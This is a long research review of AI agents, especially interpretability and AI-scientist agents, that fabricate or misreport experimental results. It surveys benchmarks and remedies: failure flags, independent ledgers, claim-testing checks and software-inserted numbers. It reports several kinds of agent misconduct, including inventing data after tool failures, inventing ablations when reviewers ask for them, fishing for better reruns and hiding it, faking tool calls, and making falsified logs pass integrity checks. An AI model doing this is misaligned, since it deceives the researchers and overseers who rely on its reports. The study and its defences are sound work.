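|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The reviewer did little better than chance with only the paper. Adding the logs and code helped with all four flaws. It helped most with test data in training, where correct verdicts rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. But Luo and colleagues had planted that flaw by editing the code and logs, so the evidence was certain to be there. They also gave the reviewer the logs and code together, so the results don't show how much the logs alone helped.

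A reviewer that flags 30% of sound projects is not ready to work unsupervised. If one project in ten had a particular flaw, the reviewer would correctly flag about 8% of all projects and wrongly flag 27%, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

None of the four flaws is fabrication, but Luo and colleagues also came across undisclosed changes of dataset. In one experiment, they flipped 20% of the labels in the test data, which should limit accuracy to about 80%. The AI Scientist v2, one of the systems, reported 100% in two runs. It had used part of the supplied data or made up a dataset, and its papers did not always disclose this. A reader can tell from a score above the known limit that something is wrong, but needs the log or the code to find the cause.

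### What the log cannot settle

Checking a claim against the log can confirm that a number came from an experiment, but not that the experiment measured the right thing. If an agent's code miscounts word positions, as HYVE's sometimes did, and the agent copies the resulting number correctly, the audit will still mark the claim "supported". Alfaqeeh and colleagues say their certificates have the same limitation. To catch such a mistake, someone has to read the code or compare the result with a planted ground truth.

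Work can also be missing from the log. *Hearsay* reports that SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the log omitted calls rejected for this reason or for an invalid argument. The saved records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate record.

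The most general limit on checking claims against a log is who keeps the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that before an auditor checks a claim, it should be clear which rule and which actions the claim covers, which records would settle it, who writes those records, and how the auditor will decide. A single reliable record of an exception contradicts a claim about every action. Such a claim is supported only if there is evidence that the records cover every action and that every action follows the rule, and it is undecidable if the records neither contradict nor support it.

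Zhao and colleagues prove that a log kept by the audited party cannot, on its own, support a claim about every run. Suppose a company reports that every patching run on head 9.4 lowered the probability of the right answer, and its log contains ten runs that all did so. The company may have done only those ten runs, or it may have left out an eleventh in which the probability rose. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if there was an eleventh run and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't.

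Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered a log since its owner signed it, but they can't reveal a run that the owner never recorded. *Hearsay* tested this kind of safeguard by making an agent's software falsify its own records in 28 runs and seal each record with a hash chain, a series of codes that exposes later edits. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check.

Careful reading also misses many altered records. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals as altered. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Comparing the records with a separate ledger of the messages between the model and the software worked far better. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged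 none of the 84 unaltered records.

How serious this is for an interpretability audit depends on whom the auditor distrusts. If the auditor suspects the language model of misreporting its experiments, the log is independent evidence, because separate software records the model's tool calls. But the company controls both the agent and the log, so the log is not independent evidence of whether the company has left out unfavourable runs.

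Even the first case isn't entirely safe, because an agent that can run code may be able to tamper with its own records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR into agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The proofs by Zhao and colleagues do not cover faked calls, because they assume the audited party may omit actions but never records one it did not take.

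The best independent record of an interpretability agent's experiments would probably be a log kept by the server that runs the network under study. The server could record every run of the network and every component that the agent changed, such as a patched attention head. The log would be complete only if the agent had no other copy of the network, and agents that study small or openly available models can often load one themselves.

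## Why agents report results they did not obtain, and what reduces it

No published study isolates why an interpretability agent misreports an experiment. The proposed causes come mostly from research on other agents. The expected answer may already be available to the model, a tool may fail, a reviewer may ask for evidence that doesn't exist, or training may have rewarded the appearance of success. The agent may also have lost the record of what it did. Several of these causes can occur in one run, which makes them hard to separate.

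### Knowing the answer in advance

An agent that already knows what a circuit does needs its experiments less, and can write a convincing account of evidence it never gathered. Haklay and colleagues saw little sign in their agent's behaviour that its model, Claude Opus 4.1, could recite the "Mary and John" circuit from memory. The agent never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, and its reproduction of the circuit contained mistakes. For another circuit, which tracks what each box contains, Claude did not seem to remember the paper but could guess a similar algorithm.

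To find out whether the agent was using its experiments, the researchers added noise to the tool outputs. Their software shuffled the values in each output, for example by reassigning the logit lens's probabilities among the words at random. It then gave the agent a mixture of the two versions:

(1 − α) · original + α · permuted

At α = 0 the agent sees the real output, and at α = 1 it sees only the shuffled output. The researchers ran the test three times at each of seven values of α and measured how many of the circuit's heads the agent explained in line with the published account. Accuracy barely changed up to α = 0.7 and fell substantially at higher values.

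The fall shows that memory alone can't explain the agent's performance, since an agent only reciting the paper would do just as well with pure noise. The flat part could mean that the agent used its memory to fill in what the noise obscured, or that it recovered the real pattern from the noisy outputs.

A made-up example shows the second reading is plausible. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.05 on each of four other words, and the software shuffles each prompt differently. At α = 0.7, the average weight over many prompts is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for "Mary" and about 0.16 for each other word, so an agent that compares prompts could still find the pattern. At α = 0.9, the averages are 0.26 and about 0.19, which are much harder to tell apart. Repeating the test on a circuit that the model can't have read about would help distinguish the readings. If accuracy stayed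 flat there too, memory would not be needed to explain it.

The noisy runs would also be a good place to check the evidence that the agent cited, which the researchers did not score. If the scrambled output put most of a head's attention on "store" and the agent's summary said "Mary", the output would contradict the summary, and the agent's memory would be the most likely source of the error.

In one case, the agent departed from the literature because of its own experiments. An earlier paper had described a head in another model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous word, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. The researchers then tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

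The usual remedy is to test agents on circuits with no published answer, as Khan and colleagues did when they left the "Mary and John" circuit out of their benchmark. This prevents recitation, but an agent can still guess. A stricter test changes the system so that the familiar answer is wrong. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on simple classifiers, including one that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They measured how often an explanation correctly predicted which way an edited input would move the classifier's output. A language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.78 (chance is 0.5). When they retrained the classifier without its most important input, the number of prior crimes, the language model's score fell to 0.54. Retraining also changes a classifier in other ways, so they treat this as a diagnostic rather than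 proof.

The equivalent for an interpretability agent would be a planted circuit that looks like a famous one but does something else. If the agent reported the famous circuit's role, with numbers to support it, that would reveal that it had misreported its results.

### Blocked work

When an experiment fails, an agent can report the failure or fill the gap. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 office-style tasks with broken tools, unsuitable files or missing documents. The instructions never encouraged lying. The researchers define "upward deception" by judging each run twice, once from the agent's final report R and once from the full record of the run τ. If Φ is 1 when the agent appears to have achieved the goal g and 0 otherwise, deception occurs when

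Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

In other words, the report shows success where the record shows failure. Like the definitions used here, this one makes no reference to intent.

| What the agent faced | What counted as deceptive | Average of 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken file reader | Answering without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| A file that lacked the answer | Answering without mentioning the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
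| An unreadable file beside a readable decoy | Using the decoy without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| No download tool | Not mentioning the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| No download tool | Passing off an invented file as the download | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
| A document that does not exist | Not mentioning the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
| A document that does not exist | Passing off an invented file as the download | 45.0% | 0–70% |

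Most of these rates measure how often agents did not disclose a problem, whether the problem was an omission or part of a fabricated result. The invented files come closest to fabricated results, but the judge model leniently treated an agent as honest if its response or the file contained any hint that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often invented files but labelled them as synthetic, so its rates were only 5% and 0%.

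The logs show that the agents knew something had gone wrong. In one run, an agent's search for a dose of the drug Xarelto printed "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Similarly, when a download failed, Goodfire's agent decided to plot the trend it expected. Such obstacles don't fully explain the misreporting, because the agents in OverclaimBench claimed complete reviews they had not done, even though nothing had stopped them from reading the files.

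Guo and colleagues then varied the instructions for three of the more deceptive models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Many of the original tasks required a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list. Removing that requirement cut the share of hidden failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM. Agents apparently invent answers more often when the format has no place for "I couldn't do this". HYVE's validation stage has the same flaw, since it calls for "support" or "refute" even after every attempt has crashed.

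Dropping the follow-up task from the download tasks also made agents somewhat more likely to admit failure, but it did not reduce the number of invented files. Telling agents not to guess or simulate, and to report any problem, helped more. The share of failures that agents hid fell from 63.8% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi and from 77.5% to 30% for GLM.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value their tools had not returned, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response stated that it had failed. Agents reported the failure honestly when they received a clear notice, but often didn't when they had to infer it. An interpretability agent would have to infer the failure if an ablation script ended normally without printing an effect.

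The paper's remedy is to add one sentence to the prompt that names a failure state the agent can report. This cut dishonest answers about tenfold and worked unchanged in three other agent frameworks. None of the nine prompts the paper examined from production frameworks included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Guo and colleagues, whose broken tools did return error messages. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark built around visible failures, also found agents claiming success after such failures. The models, the answer formats or the form of the error may explain the difference. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents treat a one-line error in the middle of a run as a minor glitch and carry on. A clear signal probably helps, but printing an error message may not be enough for an interpretability agent.

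Partial tool failures may be the most dangerous, because they leave the agent with material from which to build a false answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) studied four models in 2,100 runs with faulty tools. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of runs ended with the agent confidently asserting a specific wrong answer. When the operating system refused access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest report of failure. But when a tool succeeded only in part, even DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated in only 5.5% of its runs overall, did so in 27.2% of runs.

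The paper counts only wrong answers, so it misses invented answers that happened to be right. But the same pattern could also occur in circuit analysis, where experiments can easily fail in part. If a patching job returns effects for only 12 of 20 prompts, an agent can easily report the result as if it covered all 20. A tool could reduce that risk by returning the number of completed prompts with every average.

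### Requests from reviewers

Automated research systems often have a second model criticise a draft, and the criticism can cause fabrication. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, the writing agent revised each paper in response to AI reviewers' comments. When a reviewer complained of too few ablation studies, the agent often invented some, and the review score went up. The reviewers read only the paper, so they couldn't tell an invented ablation from a real one.

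The developers first told the writing agent not to invent data or results if a reviewer asked for a new experiment, or for an analysis that the available information couldn't support. The agent still tended to invent results unless it also had enough correct information about the real experiments. The developers therefore gave it structured summaries of each experiment's settings and outcome, and they considered this more important than the instruction.

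The paper gives no rates for either measure, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Even with both in place, at least two of the three papers the developers released described auxiliary experiments that never happened. These tended to appear in ablations and secondary analyses, which readers are less likely to check.

Choosing papers by their review scores would have made the problem worse. For one research topic, the developers released a paper that an automated reviewer had scored 6, although the system had also produced papers that scored 6.25 and 6.5. They found more invented numbers and claims in those two. This is only a few papers, but it shows how selecting papers without checking the logs can favour false reports.

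An interpretability agent could easily face the same request, because reviewers naturally ask "did you ablate it?" about any claim that a head matters. The risk of fabrication is greatest when the agent can edit the report but can no longer run experiments, because an honest answer then cannot satisfy the reviewer. A better design would let the agent run the ablation or report, without penalty, that it was not done. No study seems to have tested either option with interpretability agents.

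### Training that rewards the appearance of success

Some researchers trace false claims to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If the grader sees only the final answer, "I ran the ablation and it confirmed the role" scores the same whether or not the ablation ran. If the grader also gives completed work higher scores, the false claim scores better than "the ablation crashed". Over many tasks, the model could learn to claim success without having a general aim to deceive.

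Halstead and Westover applied this argument to OpenAI's o3-mini. They gave it a program and insisted that it work through the algorithm exactly as written, which it could not do. Given such requests, o3-mini often falsely claimed to have complied, and its written reasoning often suggested that it knew the claim was false. OpenAI had trained the model with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it answers. The part of the training that scores answers has no access to this reasoning, so it can reward a false claim to have followed instructions. Halstead and Westover offer this explanation as one hypothesis and suggest experiments to test it against others.

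The best-known case involves the larger model, o3. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research lab Transluce reported that o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code. When users questioned these fabricated results, it often defended the claim by inventing more details, such as that it had run the code on its own laptop. Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than its GPT models did, which suggested that something about how OpenAI trains or runs the reasoning models contributes. One possible reason is that training that rewards only correct final answers gives a model no reason to admit that it can't solve a problem.

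Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* likewise attributes the invented actions to too much optimisation in reinforcement learning. It adds that these may be easier to verify than other hallucinations, because the system that runs the model's code can confirm whether an action took place.

This might be worse in research than in programming. A coding agent can run a test suite to find out whether its program works, but Goodfire points out that research has no comparable check. A grader that can't verify a scientific conclusion has to judge how convincing it looks.

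Comparing different models can't show that reinforcement learning is responsible, because the models differ in many other ways. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested part of the argument more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took snapshots from a reinforcement-learning run for o3 that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described graders as rewarding completed tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leaders as preferring honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

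Each copy then faced a coding task that it could not complete without a certain tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Believes graders reward completion | Believes graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

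Late in the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed graders would reward. The 87% was close to the snapshot's rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents about honest graders accounted for most of the difference. The late snapshot may already have expected graders to reward completed tasks.

OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a second test, closer to misreporting, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap in behavior between the two beliefs was again small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

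This is good evidence that one training run made a model more sensitive to graders. It doesn't show that training causes agents to invent experimental results, because breaking a promise or falsifying a record under threat differs from filling a gap in a report. The snapshots also differ from the o3 that OpenAI released, which went through safety training.

### Lost context and faulty summaries

An agent can also make a false claim because it no longer has the information it needs, a possibility Transluce raised for o3. OpenAI's reasoning models discard their private reasoning between turns of a conversation, so when a user asks how the model reached a number, it may have no record of what it did. It then has to guess, and it may say it ran code because that is plausible.

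This has more chances to happen in long interpretability runs. The software may drop or shorten old tool outputs to save space, and agents that work from summaries, such as SAGE and HYVE, can carry an error in a summary into the report. Jr. AI Scientist also fits this explanation, because its writing agent invented less when it had fuller information about the real experiments.

Three experiments could help to tell these causes apart.

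| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | Show the model the original outputs again before it writes | Most false claims disappear |
| Faulty summary | Plant an error in the summary but leave the log intact | The report repeats the planted error |
| Training | Give copies of the model opposite beliefs about what graders reward | False claims become more or less common with the belief |

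The test for lost context is the easiest to run and the easiest to misread. A model that had learned to appear successful might also improve when shown the real outputs, because it could then report a real number as easily as an invented one. Failed experiments give clearer evidence. If the last output in the model's context before it reports an ablation effect is an out-of-memory error, lost context can't be the explanation. The agent that printed "Dose found: None" comes close to this case.

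A model's written reasoning can help explain why it reported a result it did not obtain, for example if the model writes that the ablation failed and then decides to estimate a value. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such reasoning often doesn't match the action that follows, and that a model can act on its beliefs about graders without mentioning them.

A dispute over another behaviour, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), shows how hard it is to settle why a model behaves as it does. *Why did my model do that?* varied the prompt in a test where OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 sandbag, and concluded that confusion about what the user wanted explained nearly all of it. A critic strongly disagreed about o3, citing a more detailed set of prompt changes, including some that tested whether the model responded to the consequences of its performance. Both sides used the right kind of experiment,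 but the conclusion depended on which prompt changes they considered.

### Changes to report writing

Developers can change how agents write reports before settling the cause. One common proposal is to add a critic, a second agent that looks for errors. Goodfire describes three versions. One reviews the finished work, another watches the run and intervenes when it spots a shortcut, and a third answers a researcher's questions about a session in progress. In one example, GPT-5 read the record of a Claude Sonnet 4 session and found an error in the experiment's code. Goodfire doesn't report how many errors its critics caught or missed, or how often they raised false alarms.

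A critic that only rereads the text may achieve very little. Kim and colleagues tested this as part of their work on Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), a method for checking an agent's explanation before the user sees it. Their agents explained the decisions of three trained players of Crafter, a survival game. FAX checks each draft in four steps:

1. It splits the draft into claims specific enough to test, such as "the player made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron".
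2. It identifies the evidence behind each claim, and marks claims that rest on unreliable tools or on the language model's own knowledge of the game.
3. It plans up to three tests for each marked claim. For the pickaxe claim, it could remove the iron from the scene and see whether the player still makes the pickaxe.
4. It runs the tests on the player itself and labels each claim corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.

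The agent then rewrites the explanation. It removes or corrects refuted claims, and either omits inconclusive ones or presents them as uncertain.

An evaluator model scored each explanation by using it to predict what the player would do in five altered scenes, and software ran the player in those scenes to check the predictions. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 41 scenarios with three runs each.

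| Method | Share of correct predictions | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A dashboard of raw tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Agent with no check of its draft | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Agent that rereads and revises its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

When the researchers scored identical drafts, having the agent reread and reflect generally on its draft made almost no difference (−0.002), while FAX scored 0.22 higher than reflection and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. They didn't give the other agents the same number of extra queries to the player, so some of the gain may come from additional data rather than from testing specific claims. FAX uses about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same agent without the check.

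Like a re-run, FAX would not expose an ablation the agent invented if the agent had guessed its effect correctly. It would still be valuable in circuit analysis, because each causal claim would at least be backed by a real test.

Accurate reporting of past experiments needs a different change, which is to have software write the numbers instead of the language model. Jr. AI Scientist does this for its ablation tables, using software to convert the stored results directly into finished tables. The developers say this greatly reduced copying errors, but they give no figures. The agent still writes the surrounding text, which is where the invented experiments appeared. An interpretability agent could go further and cite a tool call by its number, and software would insert the value, the metric and the number of prompts. If an ablation had crashed, the software would have no value to insert.

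A fixed structure can also help agents report failures. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, a policy that made agents report their evidence in a structured way was associated with far fewer unsupported claims, and most responses remained useful. The extra sentence in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* similarly leaves a standard failure flag in the answer that ordinary software can find.

Researchers can also exclude the agent's prose from the evidence. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with CHIVE, a system that explains unexpected behaviour in language models. An agent proposes a cause for the behaviour, edits the prompt to test it and collects new responses. In one case, Google's Gemma made a coding error, and the agent suspected that misleading parameter names were responsible. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and the system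 measured the effect of each such edit over 30 responses. Each investigation includes 5 to 15 of these experiments.

Each investigation produces a written explanation and a set of measured outcomes. Karvonen and colleagues use only the outcomes as correct answers when they evaluate other systems, because they expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to omit important details. If an agent describes an experiment it never ran, there is no measured outcome, so the made-up experiment can't affect these evaluations.

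*Would this change your answer?* specifies that its explanations concern a model's behaviour and not its internal computation, so the method would need some adapting for circuit analysis. An equivalent benchmark could ask an agent to predict the effects of ablations it hasn't run, and then have software run them. That would reward useful explanations, but a researcher would still need to check the evidence in the agent's report. CHIVE has an independent judge that scores how well the experiments support each explanation, but an explanation could score well and still misquote one of its numbers.

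## How the problem compares with fabrication by AI-scientist agents

An AI-scientist agent plans a research project, runs the experiments and writes a complete paper. Several teams have counted false reporting by these agents, but nobody seems to have done so for interpretability agents. The existing figures are hard to apply to interpretability agents because the teams counted different things from one another and the two kinds of agent work under different conditions.

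### Invented and contradicted results in finished papers

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 machine-learning research tasks and used ten of them to test how well Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carries out experiments. On eight of the ten, the agent's reported results rested on synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real run, according to judge models that could read its code and logs. Later papers often cite this result as 80%.

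Eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%. The paper's abstract also describes the 80% as "fabricated or invalidated" results, a broader category than fabrication because a real experiment can have an invalid result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about how often current agents invent data.

When the AI-scientist agent hit a runtime error or a missing piece of software, it often generated synthetic results to fill the gap and carried on, even when instructed not to fabricate anything. Goodfire's interpretability agent did much the same when it couldn't download a dataset.

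Chen and colleagues also looked for four types of error in papers by two systems, the AI Scientist v2 and their own MLR-Agent, on the same ten tasks. Two judge models flagged possible errors, and human annotators checked the evidence for each flag. More than half of each system's papers contained faked experimental results, and more than half described methods that the system never implemented. Nearly all of the AI Scientist v2's papers had both problems. Half of MLR-Agent's papers cited work that doesn't exist. Mathematical errors were rare. Since the annotators checked only what the judges had flagged, the counts exclude errors that both judges missed.

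Lee and colleagues ran a larger and more recent test, Into the Unknown. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, and nine agents each wrote a paper on every proposal. The agents received the integrity rules in advance, including a requirement that every number trace to an entry in their logs. They had no time limit, and the software could relaunch them to review and improve their work. GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 papers four times, and a paper counted as meeting a criterion only if it did so in at least three gradings.

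Only 21 papers (15.6%) met every integrity criterion. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. The other six agents failed on all 15 problems. Requiring only 90% of the criteria would have passed ten more papers, all by the same three agents, so the strictness of the rule explains only part of these results.

A paper could fail in several ways at once.

| Problem found | Papers (of 135) |
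|---|---|
| The paper and its code did not match | 90 |
| A reported number contradicted the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claimed work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions were misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded values appeared as computed results | 2 |

The 68 papers that claimed uncompleted work come closest to fabricated results as defined here. The 85 with contradicted numbers probably include many misattributions, which made up about four in five of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined in the same benchmark.

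Newer models did much better. Fourteen of Claude Opus 5's 15 papers contained a number that contradicted the evidence, compared with five of Opus 5.5's and none of GPT-6 Astra's. All three had the same tasks and judge, so much of the improvement is probably real. But the judge was GPT-6 Astra, so it graded its own papers, and an automatic checker could trace only 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers.

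To find out why so many papers failed, Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 agent runs. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but took the list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, even though four planned experiments were missing. An agent that relies on such a check can claim to have run every planned experiment without any sign that it knows the claim is false.

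### When the honest answer is failure

In most of these tasks, an agent could in principle finish the work honestly. For *SciIntegrity-Bench*, by contrast, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) wrote 33 tasks, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct, in which the only correct response is to acknowledge that the work can't be done as asked. They gave every task to seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and labelled the 231 runs by hand.

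Explicit misconduct occurred in 36 runs (15.6%). Adding runs that were unsound but not dishonest raises the share to 34.2%. Kimi 2.5 Pro produced 12 of the 36 and Claude produced one. Not all 36 involved fabricated results, since the tasks also cover faults such as treating a correlation as a cause.

Claude's one failure was a clear fabrication. The task was to give maintenance advice based on a file of sensor readings, but the file contained only column headings. Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave figures for vibration and bearing temperature, and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that did not appear in the file.

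This benchmark's standard instructions forbade agents to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. For the three tasks with missing data, Yang and colleagues ran every model on each task three times with these instructions and three times without them.

| Outcome | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the task with synthetic data | 36 of 63 runs | 35 of 63 runs |
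| Agent fabricated data and did not disclose it | 13 of 63 runs | 2 of 63 runs |

The pressure to finish barely affected whether agents generated data, but it strongly affected whether they admitted it. The models usually made the same choice each time, so the 63 runs provide closer to 21 independent observations. The paper also reports that every model generated data in all three tasks, which is inconsistent with its own counts of generated data in just over half the runs.

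An interpretability agent could be given a similar instruction, such as "do not stop until you have explained every component". If it behaved like these models, the instruction would make it more likely to hide an invented ablation but no more likely to invent one, though nobody has tested this.

### Accurate numbers in misleading papers

An agent can also mislead readers without inventing a number. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after allowing for its slower training, and Fable's achieved no real improvement.

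Fable and Sol both reran nearly identical training runs to get better scores, and their logs show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, Fable mentioned these reruns only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its write-up at all.

If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will beat the average run by about 1.5 points, even if the method does nothing. Each score came from a real run, so checking the scores against the log would find no mismatch. Under the definitions used here, reporting only the best run is selective reporting, and an auditor would have to count the runs behind each score to find it. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups, though not directly untrue, hid that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

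*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts by a team of language-model agents to write a machine-learning paper. Three attempts failed, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the paper from the fourth. Trehan and Chopra list six recurring failures but did not measure how often each occurred.

Three of the six failures could easily make a report inaccurate. When training ran too long, agents replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one. In long sessions, they lost track of settings they had chosen earlier. They also declared success after obvious failures. One agent reported that its method matched the baseline, when the baseline had scored less than a tenth of its published result. The other three failures (relying on familiar tools, limited knowledge of the field and poor experimental design) are more likely to weaken the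 research than to make the report inaccurate.

Trehan and Chopra traced the false declarations of success to agents that evaluated an experiment by reading earlier reports instead of the raw logs. The interpretability system SAGE has a similar weakness because its reviewer works from a summary. Trehan and Chopra also compare their agents' behaviour to the "p-hacking" and "eureka"-ing that Goodfire saw in its interpretability agents. This is one of the few direct comparisons between AI-scientist agents and interpretability agents, but it is based on anecdotes about both.

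### Why the figures cannot be averaged or borrowed

| Study | What it counted | Result | Unit | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench, Claude Code | Results based on synthetic or placeholder data | 8 of 10 | Task | Judge models |
| MLR-Bench, two systems | Faked experimental results | More than half of 10, for each system | Paper | Judge models; humans checked the flags |
| Into the Unknown | Failure on at least one integrity criterion | 114 of 135 | Paper | GPT-6 Astra |
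| Into the Unknown | False claims of completed work | 68 of 135 | Paper | GPT-6 Astra |
| SciIntegrity-Bench | Explicit misconduct of any kind | 36 of 231 | Run on a task with no honest way to finish | The researchers |
| SciIntegrity-Bench | Undisclosed fabrication, under pressure to finish | 13 of 63 | Run on a task with missing data | The researchers |
| Owen and Bye | Write-ups with inflated results | 2 of 2 | Write-up | The researchers |
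| Trehan and Chopra | Kinds of failure | Six kinds, no rate | Four attempts at a paper | The researchers |

The failure rates of the three benchmarks can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. In one benchmark, 80% of tasks had synthetic data; in Into the Unknown, 84% of papers had at least one integrity failure; and in SciIntegrity-Bench, 16% of runs had misconduct, in situations designed to provoke it. By coincidence, 15.6% is both the share of papers that passed in Into the Unknown and the share of runs with misconduct in SciIntegrity-Bench.

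The results also depend on which model does the judging. On a ten-point scale for soundness in MLR-Bench, Gemini gave the AI Scientist v2's papers an average of 5.0 and MLR-Agent's papers 2.0. Claude reversed the ranking, giving them 2.4 and 5.6. The same judge can also reach different verdicts on the same paper. When GPT-6 Astra graded 52 papers from Into the Unknown four times each, its verdict on integrity was the same every time for 86.5% of them. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figure was 69.2%.

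A further obstacle is that the figures depend on how often an experiment fails. Let b be the share of experiments that fail beyond repair, q the chance that an agent hides an invented result after such a failure, and r the chance that it misreports an experiment that worked. The overall rate of misreporting is then

f = bq + (1 − b)r

Every experiment in SciIntegrity-Bench is blocked by design. When data were missing and agents were under pressure to finish, they reported false results in about 21% of runs (13 of 63). If interpretability agents did so at the same rate when an experiment failed beyond repair, and never otherwise, about 1% of all their experiments would be falsely reported if 5% failed this way, and about 10% if half did. Interpretability agents probably also make some false reports when nothing blocks their work, since the agents in OverclaimBench did. No study gives either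 rate for an interpretability agent.

### How the two kinds of agent differ

Some differences between the agents should affect how often they misreport, though the evidence for most of these effects is thin.

| Difference | AI-scientist agent | Interpretability agent | Likely effect on the interpretability agent's rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and number of claims | A full paper with many results | Often a sentence or a short paragraph | Lower per report; unclear per claim | Expected |
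| Tools | Mostly its own code | Fixed tools, its own code or both | With fixed tools, less invented data but perhaps more misattribution | Expected |
| Cost of re-running | Often hours of computing | Often much less, on small models | Lower | Expected |
| Planted ground truth | Rarely available | Available in test systems | None directly; higher if training rewards only the explanation | Expected |
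| Pressure for a positive result | Usually strong | Usually weaker | Lower | Partly measured, in AI-scientist agents only |

Longer reports are more likely to contain a false claim mostly because they make more claims. But an interpretability agent may write thousands of short reports. If 5% of the explanations for an autoencoder with 16,000 features came with false evidence, 800 explanations would be affected. Short reports probably also contain different errors, with fewer misquoted results and more omissions, as in HYVE's one-sentence descriptions.

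Fixed tools should make some kinds of fabrication harder. If a patching tool runs the network and returns the effect, an agent can't put synthetic data into the experiment, though it can still misquote the output or claim a call it never made. An agent that writes its own code can generate the data, hard-code the answer or implement something other than what it describes. Such mismatches can be common, as with the 90 papers in Into the Unknown that didn't match their code. Interpretability systems such as HYVE, MAIA and Goodfire's Scribe also write code, so this difference only partly separates them from AI-scientist agents.

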